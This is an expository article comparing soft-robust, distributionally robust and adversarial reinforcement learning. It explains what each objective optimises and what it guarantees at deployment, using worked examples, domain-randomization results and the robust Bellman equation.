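# Soft-robust, distributionally robust and adversarial reinforcement learning: what each formulation optimises and what it guarantees at deployment

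## What can differ between training and deployment?

Engineers often train a reinforcement learning agent in a simulator because trials on real machines are expensive. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a simulator rarely captures every physical property of the real system. Practitioners call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. A mismatch also arises without a simulator when someone estimates the environment's behaviour from limited data, or when the environment changes after training.

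Robust reinforcement learning aims to prepare agents for such differences, and its methods fall into three main families. Soft-robust training maximises average performance over many possible environments. Distributionally robust training maximises performance under the worst environment, or the worst probability distribution, in a set the designer specifies beforehand. Adversarial training pits the agent against a second learner that earns reward when the agent does badly.

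### The decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), define it by finite sets of states and actions, a reward for each move, a table of transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart has to keep a pole upright. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′). "Markov" refers to the assumption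 that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

Here, "model" means the transition function p, never a neural network. The nominal model is the one that training or estimation uses as its reference, such as the simulator's physics or the transition frequencies in a data set.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for acting. In its most general form, it maps the whole history of states and actions to a probability for each available action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) notes that for many objectives in an ordinary MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. These policies are the easiest to store and explain. Grand-Clément gives the example of a treatment rule, where a doctor would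 struggle to justify a random draw. When the model is uncertain, memory and randomness can both improve a policy.

The return of a policy is the reward it can expect to accumulate. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the return of policy π under model p is

J_p(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the expectation over everything random in the run. Derman and colleagues use the long-run average reward per step instead. The choice affects some proofs, but J_p(π) can stand for either. The subscript matters more: one policy has a different return under each model, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the return under the nominal one.

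### Where a perturbation can enter

The most direct change is in the dynamics. Derman and colleagues took a nominal pole length of 0.3 for their cart-pole and drew five other lengths around it. A controller tuned to one length then has to balance a pole that falls faster or slower than the one it was tuned for. Outside forces, such as a gust of wind against a drone, also count as changes in the dynamics because they alter where the system goes next. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* treats them as a separate category because the idea comes from control engineering.

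The action a system carries out can differ from the one its policy chose. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists actuator noise, limited power and outright failure as causes. For example, a robot arm commanded to make a full turn might make only three quarters of one. The policy outputs π(s), but the environment receives ν(π(s)), where ν is the perturbation.

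Third, observations can differ. A self-driving car's camera or laser scanner may report s̃ when the true state is s, because of sensor error, limited range or deliberate tampering. The policy chooses an action based on s̃, but the car's next state depends on that action and the true state s.

Other agents can also behave differently at deployment. The same car may train among simulated drivers who keep their distance, then meet drivers on the road who do not, even though its engine and sensors have not changed.

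Rewards can also differ between training and deployment. Grand-Clément regards uncertain rewards as a somewhat easier case and, like most of this literature, concentrates on transitions. This focus is still fairly general, because some other differences can be expressed as changes in the transition probabilities p. Suppose a faulty motor replaces each command with another action according to fixed odds. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with a different p, which is the average of the old transition probabilities weighted by those odds. Other drivers can also be modelled as part of p if their behaviour depends only on the current state.

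Observation errors also look like altered dynamics to the agent, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes, but two different true states can produce the same reading, so the sequence of readings may no longer be Markov. A set of alternative transition functions over the true states therefore does not automatically cover a failing sensor.

### Startup or teaching: a small example

Derman and colleagues motivate their method with a career choice. An agent that wants to make money can found a startup, which may bring a fortune or bankruptcy, teach school, which carries little risk and little reward, or choose an intermediate strategy. Their MDP has seven states, consisting of a starting state and a success and a failure state for each of the three actions. The probability of success, p, is the same for all three actions, so p alone determines the transition probabilities.

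In their example, the startup yields 100,000 or −100,000, the intermediate strategy 5,000 or −100, and teaching 2,000 or 0. The nominal p is 0.8, and the uncertainty set, which contains the models the designer considers possible, includes p values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The intermediate strategy has a higher expected payoff than teaching, the supposedly cautious choice, at every p in the set. Even at 0.1, its expected payoff is 410, compared with 200 for teaching.

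In a smaller version with rounder numbers, each action is best under a different one of three possible models. The risky action has a reward of +10 on success and −10 on failure, the middle one +6 or −2, and the cautious one +2 or 0.

| Action | Success / failure | Expected payoff at p = 0.3 | at p = 0.6 | at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +10 / −10 | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | +6 / −2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
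| Cautious | +2 / 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Each entry is the success payoff times p plus the failure payoff times 1 − p. For the risky action at p = 0.6, that is 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 2. Because an episode is one decision, each entry is also J_p(π) for the policy that always takes that entry's action.

Suppose the nominal model is p = 0.9. An agent that trains only on this model learns the risky action, which earns 8 on average, compared with 5.2 for the middle action and 1.8 for the cautious one. Randomising would not help, because under a known model a mixture earns the weighted average of its parts. An even mix of risky and cautious, for example, earns 4.9. If deployment matches training, the risky action is the right choice. At p = 0.6 it still has a positive average return, but earns 0.8 less than the middle action would. At p = 0.3 it loses 4 on average, while the cautious action would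 gain 0.6.

By the same arithmetic, the risky action is best when p exceeds 2/3, the cautious one when p is below 1/3, and the middle one in between. The damage from a modelling error therefore depends on how close p is to one of these thresholds as well as on the size of the error. An error of a few percentage points would not change the decision if p were around 0.9, but it could if p were around 0.65.

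### Chance, ignorance and how long a model lasts

Even when p is known to be 0.9, the startup fails one time in ten and loses 10. More data on p will not remove this randomness, but data do reduce uncertainty about which model is correct. Grand-Clément describes the standard way to represent that uncertainty, which is to estimate the transition probabilities p̂ from observed frequencies and include every model whose entries lie within ε of p̂. ε can be smaller for transitions that appear often in the data and larger for rare ones.

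*Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a related pair of terms from decision theory. Risk is exposure to uncertain outcomes whose probabilities are known, while ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A problem can involve both. A designer who does not know p but assigns probabilities to the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 treats uncertainty about the model as a further layer of risk. If the designer doubts those probabilities as well, ambiguity remains.

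The layers are hard to tell apart in a single venture. A startup whose p is known to be 0.6 and one whose p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 both succeed with probability 0.6 and have an expected payoff of 2. The difference appears over ten ventures. If p is known to be 0.6, the expected total is 20. If p is unknown but the same in all ten, the expected total is −40 when p is 0.3 and +80 when p is 0.9, and only the average of the two is 20.

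This second case is static uncertainty, where one unknown model holds for the whole deployment. Under resampled uncertainty, a new model is drawn from the possible ones at every step. If p is redrawn independently before each of the ten ventures, the results have the same distribution as they would with p fixed at 0.6. A wrongly measured arm length on a robot is an example of static uncertainty. Gusts of wind are closer to the resampled case, and many practical cases, such as a slowly wearing joint, lie between the two.

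Under static uncertainty, an agent can learn about the true model during deployment. Grand-Clément shows this with an MDP of three states: a start, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, both of which lead back to the start. One action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, and the two possible models differ only in which action does which. The best stationary policy chooses between the actions with equal probability at every visit to the start and guarantees a return of ½ · γ/(1 − γ²). A policy with memory chooses at random only on the first visit, then repeats that action if it led to the good state and switches if it didn't. Its return is γ(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) under either model. At γ = 0.9, this is about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy and 4.74 for an agent that knew the model from the start.

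This entire advantage depends on the model staying fixed. If an opponent can swap the two models before each visit, past observations carry no information about the next move, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37. Redrawing the model at random with even odds before each visit has the same effect, because either action then reaches the good state half the time.

Papers differ in whether they assume the model stays fixed or can change at each step. Suilen and colleagues trace a related distinction to two early treatments of robust MDPs, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In these, an adversary either commits to one choice for each state and action or chooses again at each step. The worst-case value is the same in both cases when the agent and the adversary use stationary policies and the adversary's choices at different states and actions are independent. The distinction matters only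 where a process can revisit a state, so it doesn't affect a single career choice. A multi-environment MDP, which Suilen and colleagues also describe, is static by definition, since it consists of a finite list of models, one of which holds throughout. In the distributionally robust MDPs in Grand-Clément's notes, the model is redrawn at every step.

### What each formulation maximises

P denotes the uncertainty set, ω a fixed probability distribution over P, and M an ambiguity set, which is a set of such distributions. The objectives differ only in how they treat the subscript p in J_p(π).

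| Objective | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | max over π of J_p̂(π) | the best return under the reference model p̂ |
| Average (soft-robust) | max over π of E[J_p(π)], p drawn from ω | the best average return when models occur with the odds ω |
| Worst case | max over π of min over p in P of J_p(π) | the best return under the least favourable model |
| Distributionally robust | max over π of min over μ in M of E[J_p(π)], p drawn from μ | the best average return under the least favourable odds |
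| Adversarial | max over π of min over p in P of J_p(π), with a learned opponent searching for the minimum | the best return against the worst that the opponent finds |

Optimising the average requires the designer to give each model a probability. Derman and colleagues treat these probabilities as prior information about the models. Optimising the worst case requires only the list of models and ignores any knowledge of which are likely. The distributionally robust objective uses partial knowledge, for instance that the probabilities lie near an estimate.

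In the formulas with a minimum, the policy is chosen first and the minimum is then taken against that policy. Grand-Clément describes this as a zero-sum game against an adversary, sometimes called "Nature". In the basic version, the adversary fixes one model before the run begins, while the policy can react to everything it observes during the run.

The terminology varies more between papers than the formulas do. Grand-Clément reserves "uncertainty set" for a set of models and "ambiguity set" for a set of distributions over models, whereas Xu and colleagues call both ambiguity sets. Readers therefore have to check whether the minimum in each paper is over models or distributions.

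Adversarial training can have the same objective as the worst-case formulation, but it searches for the minimum by training a second policy, which gains whatever reward the first one loses. This opponent has to find bad conditions by trial and error and may miss the worst of them. It also need not choose a transition function. Depending on the method, it applies external forces to the robot, alters its commands or distorts its observations, and the minimum is then taken over those interventions instead of over P. Xu and colleagues observe that many methods use such an opponent to represent natural disturbances rather than an actual attacker. The designer still has to decide how strong the opponent's interventions can be.

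## What does training on an average over models guarantee?

Derman and colleagues write the soft-robust objective, the average return under the designer's weights ω, as

J̄(π) = E[J_p(π)], with p drawn from ω

In the startup problem, equal weights on the three models give the risky action an average of (−4 + 2 + 8)/3 = 2, the middle action 2.8 and the cautious action 1.2. Soft-robust training therefore picks the middle action, whereas nominal training at p = 0.9 picked the risky one. Different weights can change which action soft-robust training picks.

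| Weights on p = 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | Average p | Risky | Middle | Cautious | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | Middle |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.78 | 5.6 | 4.24 | 1.56 | Risky |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.33 | −3.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Cautious |

The weights determine how cautious the policy is. With a weight of 0.7 on the favourable model, the soft-robust choice is the same as the nominal one, and the agent still loses 4 on average if p turns out to be 0.3. The cautious action is better only when nearly all the weight is on p = 0.3, and then by 0.02.

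Derman and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. Putting more weight on pessimistic models gives a more robust policy, and putting all the weight on one model is equivalent to ordinary training. In their experiments they drew the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so the weights did not reflect evidence about which models were likely. On the cart-pole, one draw gave a policy between the nominal and worst-case ones, and another gave a policy that performed much like the worst-case one.

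### The soft-robust actor-critic

Their algorithm belongs to the actor-critic family, which learns two things side by side. The actor is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ. The critic is an estimate V̂(s) of how much better or worse than average the future looks from state s. The algorithm also uses the average model p̄ = E[p], whose transition probabilities are the ω-weighted averages of those in the uncertainty set. It repeats five steps:

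1. In state s the agent draws an action a from its current policy, and the nominal model returns a reward r and a next state.
2. The agent moves its running estimate of the average reward slightly towards r: Ĵ ← (1 − ξ)Ĵ + ξr.
3. It computes an error, δ = r − Ĵ + Σ p̄(s, a, s′)V̂(s′) − V̂(s), where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.
4. It adjusts the critic in proportion to δ, so that V̂(s) rises after a positive error and falls after a negative one.
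5. It adjusts θ so that action a becomes more probable in state s if δ was positive and less probable if δ was negative.

At the third step, an ordinary actor-critic uses the value of the state the agent reached instead of the sum. The soft-robust version samples the next state from the nominal model but values the move using p̄. Suppose the simulator has p = 0.9 and the weights are equal. The startup then succeeds in nine training episodes out of ten, but the sum uses p̄ = 0.6 and values the risky action at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

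Derman and colleagues prove that, if the critic's approximation error is small enough, the parameters converge with probability one to a neighbourhood of a local maximum of J̄, so a better policy may exist elsewhere. The proof weights each state by how often the policy visits it under p̄, but the algorithm as they describe it samples from the nominal model. The sampled state frequencies match those weights exactly only if the agent samples from p̄ instead.

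### Average return and the return of the average model

The third step assumes that planning in the average model maximises the average return. This is true for a single decision because each action's expected payoff is linear in p. The average of the payoffs therefore equals the payoff at the average p, as every row of the table above shows.

The same holds over many steps if the model is resampled at each step. The probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is then p̄(s, a, s′) whatever happened earlier, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with transition function p̄.

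Under static uncertainty, the average reward over models generally differs from the reward in the average model. For example, a process with two states and no choices might give a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 2. At each step, it leaves state 2 with probability 0.5 and state 1 with probability x, where x is fixed at either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal odds. In the long run, departures from state 1 balance arrivals, so the share of time spent there is 0.5/(0.5 + x), which is also the average reward per step. That is 0.833 if x = 0.1 and 0.357 if x = 0.9, with an average of 0.595. The average model has x = 0.5, which gives 0.5.

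The gap can change a decision. Given a choice between this process and a constant reward of 0.55 per step, a planner using the average model would take the constant reward, even though the process has the higher average return. The average model can also overestimate the return. If state 2 gave the reward instead of state 1, the average return would be 0.405, but the average model would still predict 0.5.

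Corollary 3.1 of Derman and colleagues equates J̄(π) with the average reward under p̄. For the two-state process with one fixed x, however, J̄(π) is 0.595 and the average reward under p̄ is 0.5. They differ because the proof replaces the average of a product, p(s, a, s′) times the value of s′, with the product of the two averages. This step is valid if the transition probabilities at s don't affect the value of s′, but they do affect it when the process can return from s′ to s, because the same probabilities then apply again.

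The paper's appendix deals with the problem by treating every visit to a state as a visit to a new state with its own independent draw. The corollary therefore holds under resampled uncertainty, and also under static uncertainty if no run visits a state twice and the draws at different states are independent. The agent is trained for resampled uncertainty, but the cart-pole tests meet neither condition, because the pole keeps one length throughout an episode and that length affects the dynamics in every state.

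### Static uncertainty and the optimiser's curse

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) analyse the static problem directly in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They use Bayes' rule and a fixed set of recorded transitions to update a prior over models to a posterior, which serves as ω. Their objective includes a tail-risk term, but when that term's weight is zero, the objective is the average return J̄ with one model for the whole deployment.

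The static average is much harder to optimise than the average model, which is an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms solve efficiently. Lobo and colleagues show that finding the best stationary policy for the static average is NP-hard, whether the policy is deterministic or randomised, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. They give an exact method for deterministic policies in small problems and an approximation for larger ones.

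The static average gives an unbiased forecast of its own performance, so it avoids the optimiser's curse. This curse affects planners who choose the option with the highest estimated return, because that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each is independently estimated at 4 or 6 with equal odds. The higher estimate is 6 in three cases out of four, so on average the planner expects 5.5 but receives 5.

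Lobo and colleagues measure the curse by the post-decision surprise, the true return of the chosen policy minus its predicted return. They prove that this surprise is zero in expectation under the static average, because the posterior gives the correct odds for the true model given the data, and the predicted return is the average over those odds. Picking the policy with the highest prediction introduces no bias if every prediction is a correct average.

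The average model lacks this property because a planner who maximises over its predictions favours the ones that are too high. Its predictions can err in either direction, like the 0.5 in the two-state process. In a simulation with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions, a planner who used the raw transition frequencies did clearly worse on average than predicted. Using the average model reduced this shortfall slightly, and using the static average removed it.

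The theorem averages over many data sets and many true models, so a particular deployment can still earn less than expected. It also assumes that the prior is right. Lobo and colleagues ensured this in their simulation by drawing the true model from the prior, but a designer has no such assurance. Someone who uses the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the startup problem expects 5.6 from the risky action. If the three models are in fact equally likely, the action averages 2, which is 3.6 less than the forecast and 0.8 less than the middle action's average.

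### Domain randomization

Robotics engineers often train on an average over models by using domain randomization. The simulator redraws some of its parameters at random, usually at the start of each episode, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on the resulting mixture. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) writes the objective as the expected return over a distribution of environments. This objective is J̄ with the randomization distribution as ω, and the uncertainty is static because the parameters stay fixed during an episode.

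*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, friction and contact forces. Only dynamics randomization changes the model in the sense used here. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the idea beyond robots to language-model agents that call software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and actuator faults with temporary API errors.

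*GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example, training a simulated quadrotor to balance an inverted pendulum. Every ten episodes, the simulator rescaled the mass, the inertia and the motors' response times by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy trained this way scored lower during training than one trained with fixed parameters, 398 against 428. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized dynamics, it scored higher, 643 against 440, although scores varied widely, with spreads of 232 and 176. The test measured an average over varied dynamics, the kind of quantity domain randomization maximises.

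*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) explains that its soft-robust algorithm and domain randomization both average over models, but at different points. Under domain randomization, the agent acts in each of the varied environments, computes an error from each recorded transition and averages the errors. The soft-robust agent acts only in the nominal environment. For each state and action it meets there, it computes the next state under every model in the set, averages the values of those next states and then computes a single error.

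At a fixed state and action, the soft-robust update and training on randomized episodes move a critic with a squared-error loss in the same direction. They differ in how much weight each model gets at each state. The soft-robust update weights the models by ω everywhere, while randomized episodes give a model more weight in the states where it spends more time. In the two-state process, for example, if the runs with x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 are equally long, most visits to state 1 come from the run with x = 0.1, so in the pooled data the process leaves state 1 in 34% of visits instead of 50%. A process with x = 0.34 spends 0.595 of its time in state 1, which is the correct static average.

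### Memory

Each randomized episode uses one model throughout, so a policy with memory can work out which model it is in. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) formalises this as a latent MDP. The simulator draws one MDP from a set for each episode, and the agent does not observe which one. The best policy for the average return generally depends on the history, even though the best policy for each MDP alone does not.

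The startup problem shows the effect if the agent makes two ventures in a row under the same unknown p, with equal starting weights on 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle action is the best first choice. If the first venture succeeds, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The average p rises to 0.7, above the threshold of 2/3, so the risky action is best for the second venture. If the first venture fails, the average p drops to 0.45 and the middle action remains best. This strategy earns 2.8 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 5.84 on average, while always choosing the middle action earns 5.6.

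The advantage can be much larger, as in Grand-Clément's three-state example, where memory raised the return from 2.37 to 4.29. When the two models are equally likely, the average model predicts a return of 2.37 for every policy, so a planner who relies on it has no reason to prefer the policy that learns.

In practice, engineers use recurrent neural networks such as LSTMs, which carry information from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues note that these networks can identify properties of the current environment and adjust their behaviour without training on the real system. A network that receives only the current state cannot do this unless that state reveals the model.

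### Theory of the sim-to-real gap

Chen and colleagues study the sim-to-real gap of a policy trained this way, which they define as the return of the best policy for the real environment minus the trained policy's return there. They assume that the real environment is one of the simulator's M models, that the randomization is uniform, and that training finds the best history-dependent policy for the average.

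The central step is to turn a bound on the average gap into a bound on the gap for each model. Suppose some policy has a gap of at most C on every model. The domain-randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C. Its gaps on the M models therefore add up to at most MC, and since none is negative, no single gap can exceed MC. In the startup problem with equal weights, the middle action has gaps of 0.2, 0 and 2.8. Their average is 1, which by itself guarantees only that none exceeds 3. With 1,000 models, an average gap of 1 would still allow a gap of 1,000 on one of them.

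What remains is to find a policy with a small C. If every pair of models differs noticeably in at least one state and action, the agent can visit the informative places, identify the model and then act optimally. The bound on the gap then grows only with log³ H, where H is the number of steps in an episode and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Without this separation, the bound is of order

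D√(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits the expected time needed to travel between any two states. Leaving the logarithm aside, an episode 100 times longer has a bound ten times larger, so the guaranteed loss per step is ten times smaller. Chen and colleagues also show that some sets of models force a gap of order √(DMH) on every policy, so the dependence on H can't improve much in general.

The assumption about D matters for safety because it means the agent can recover from any mistake it makes while identifying the model. A drone that crashes while learning how strong the wind is, for example, can't recover to use what it has learned. Chen and colleagues construct a case without this assumption in which the gap grows in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

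For infinite sets of models, the guarantee requires returns to vary smoothly near the real environment, and the bound divides by the probability that the simulator draws a model close to it. Widening the randomization makes the range more likely to include the real environment, but lowers the probability of drawing a model close to it. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten independent, uniformly drawn parameters, the chance of a draw close to the real values in all ten falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

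Data from the real system can narrow the range of models used in training. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a method that fits the randomization distribution to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood. They prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the amount of data grows. The average return then approaches the return under the true model. They also tighten the bound for well-separated models from log³ H to log H.

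One of the conditions is identifiability, meaning that no other distribution in the fitted family predicts the recorded transitions equally well. The startup problem shows how this can fail. A fixed p of 0.6 and even odds on 0.3 and 0.9 both predict success six times in ten, so a likelihood that scores each outcome separately can't distinguish them. Identifiability also fails when nothing in the data depends on a parameter. For example, recordings of a car that include no sharp turns may not determine its grip in sharp turns. Fickinger and colleagues show that without identifiability the fit approaches a set of equally good explanations, but they give no general bound on the size of that set.

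Other recent results concern the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and control input plus noise, and the goal is to minimise a quadratic cost. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller after N experiments on the real system. The first treats the estimated model as true, the second minimises the worst excess cost over a confidence region around the estimate, and the third minimises the average cost over the same region.

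With enough data, the average-based controller's excess cost falls at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for the worst-case controller also falls as 1/N, where N is the amount of data, but with a larger leading term. With little data, the worst-case controller has the advantage because it needs only a rough estimate of the system to stabilise it. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that domain randomization, the average-based method, needs an amount of data between those of the other two methods before its guarantee applies. Their experiments support this conjecture.

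*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) gives an algorithm for minimising the average cost over a finite sample of linear systems. It starts from a controller that stabilises every sampled system and keeps each update small enough that the new controller does too. The average cost then falls at every iteration. The method requires such a starting controller to exist, and the proof of stability covers only the sampled systems, which may not include the real one.

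Most robots are nonlinear and can take a continuous range of actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, all bounds on the sim-to-real gap under domain randomization rely on a finite set of actions. The bounds of Fujinami and colleagues are an exception because they cover continuous actions, but they apply only to linear systems. For a neural network controlling a nonlinear robot, the evidence for domain randomization is still mainly experimental.

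### What a high mean allows

A soft-robust policy with J̄(π) = 95 has an average return of 95 over models drawn from ω. This average alone guarantees little about the return on any one model. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 100. The average shortfall from 100 is then 5, so at most 10% of models, weighted by ω, can return 50 or less, because a larger share would push the average shortfall above 5. A policy that returns 100 on 90% of models and 50 on the rest reaches this limit. A policy that returns 100 on 95% of models and 0 on the other 5% also has an average return of 95.

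In general, if no return exceeds B and the mean is m, the share of models with a return of t or less is at most

(B − m)/(B − t)

for any t below m. Raising the mean from 95 to 99 lowers the limit at t = 50 from 10% to 2%. If returns have no upper limit, the mean gives no such bound, because very high returns on a few models can offset poor returns on many others.

The protection an average gives also depends on how the designer scores failure. In the linear quadratic problem, a controller that leaves a system unstable has infinite cost. As Fujinami and colleagues point out, the average cost is therefore infinite if the controller leaves any set of models with positive probability unstable. A finite average thus guarantees stability on all models except a set of probability zero. In the cart-pole task of Derman and colleagues, by contrast, returns lie between 0 and 200, so a policy could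 drop the pole almost at once on 5% of models and still average close to 190.

The mean is also a more reliable guide to the return of a fleet than to that of a single robot. If a manufacturer ships 1,000 robots whose physical parameters vary independently according to ω, the fleet's average return will probably be close to J̄(π). Each robot has one fixed set of parameters p, so its expected return stays at J_p(π) however long it runs.

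These percentages all refer to ω. If the models that return 50 or less have a combined weight of 10% in training but occur three times as often in deployment, they account for 30% of deployments. A model with zero weight under ω doesn't affect the average, so a high J̄(π) doesn't guarantee any minimum return on that model.

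## What does planning for the worst model guarantee?

The worst-case objective scores each policy by its lowest expected return under any model in the uncertainty set P, so good returns on other models can't make up for a bad one. In the startup problem, all three actions do worst at p = 0.3, where the risky action loses 4 on average, the middle one earns 0.4 and the cautious one earns 0.6. The cautious action is therefore the best choice under this objective. Randomising doesn't help, because any mixture of the actions also does worst at p = 0.3, where it earns a weighted average of those three figures.

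An MDP with an uncertainty set and this objective is called a robust MDP. The motivation given in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) is that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often hard to estimate accurately. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) develops the theory for finite and infinite horizons.

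The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the deployed model p* lies in P, then

J_p*(π) ≥ min over p in P of J_p(π)

because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any member of it. The right-hand side is the robust value of π. The bound needs no probabilities for the models and holds for each of them separately. It also holds for a policy that isn't optimal, as long as someone has computed that policy's own worst case or a figure below it.

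The bound applies to the expected return, so single episodes can fall below it. The middle action has a robust value of 0.4, but at p = 0.3 its return is −2 in seven out of ten episodes. The bound does not apply if p* lies outside P. At p = 0.2, for instance, the cautious action averages only 0.4.

### The robust Bellman equation

With three actions and three models, a designer can check every combination. With 20 states and three actions per state, there are already 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, stationary deterministic policies. Ordinary MDPs avoid this search through dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Iyengar proves that the same approach works in the robust case with the equation

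v(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

Here v(s) is the best return the agent can guarantee from state s, P(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a, and the sum runs over next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

An update takes a current guess for v and computes the right-hand side. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, give an example with four possible next states. The reward plus the discounted value of reaching each one is 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the nominal probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The set contains every distribution whose entries differ from the nominal ones by at most ξ in total. With ξ = 0.4, the update goes as follows:

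1. Under the nominal probabilities, the action is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.6.
2. The worst distribution comes from moving probability from the best next state to the worst. Moving an amount m changes two entries by m each, so ξ = 0.4 allows m = 0.2. This takes all the probability away from the state worth 4.
3. The worst distribution is therefore 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives a value of 2.0.
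4. The same calculation for the other actions gives each one a worst-case value, and v(s) becomes the largest. If a second action leads with certainty to an outcome worth 2.2, ordinary planning prefers the first action at 2.6, but the robust update prefers the second and sets v(s) to 2.2.

The algorithm does this in every state, then repeats with the new values. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, so 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 reduce the error to less than 1% of its original size. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal policy.

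Finding the inner minimum takes some extra computation. Iyengar describes sets for which it typically increases computation by a factor logarithmic in the number of states. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, report the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion. General-purpose solvers are much slower because their running time can grow with the cube of the number of states. For sets like the one in the example, Ho and colleagues give specialised algorithms that ran over 1,000 times faster than the commercial solver Gurobi on small problems.

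### Why rectangularity matters

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. Its solution is the worst case over P only if these minimizing choices together form a single model in P. Rectangular sets have this property. If a rectangular set contains two models, it also contains every model whose transitions come from one of them in some states and from the other in the rest.

Grand-Clément suggests a quick check that no unknown parameter appears in the transitions out of two different states. Separate estimates for each state meet this condition, but the cart-pole task does not, because its single unknown pole length affects the transitions out of more than one state.

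For a fixed policy, rectangularity makes the search for the worst model an MDP. The adversary's actions in state s are the distributions in the set for that state, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The adversary can therefore optimise one state at a time, as an agent does in an ordinary MDP.

Without rectangularity, finding the worst model can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a traveller who moves between n towns along one-way roads. The traveller makes no decisions and earns 1 on each visit to the starting town and nothing elsewhere. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the roads into it, which prevents the adversary from choosing each town's probabilities independently.

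Under the constraint, the average time between visits to the starting town is at most n steps. The traveller's return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), with equality only if every round trip takes exactly n steps, which requires a tour that passes through every town once. With four towns and γ = 0.9, a full tour gives a return of 2.91, while going back and forth between the start and one neighbour gives 5.26. Computing the worst-case return therefore also determines whether a full tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

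The difficulty arises even with a single policy to evaluate and a convex uncertainty set, one that contains every weighted average of its members. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard for general sets, convex or not, so the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

### Two kinds of rectangular set

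The Bellman equation above lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each action in each state. Sets that allow this are sa-rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, the choices are independent between states but may be linked between actions in the same state. Ho and colleagues explain that the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the probabilities when the set is sa-rectangular, but has to choose them for all actions beforehand when it is s-rectangular.

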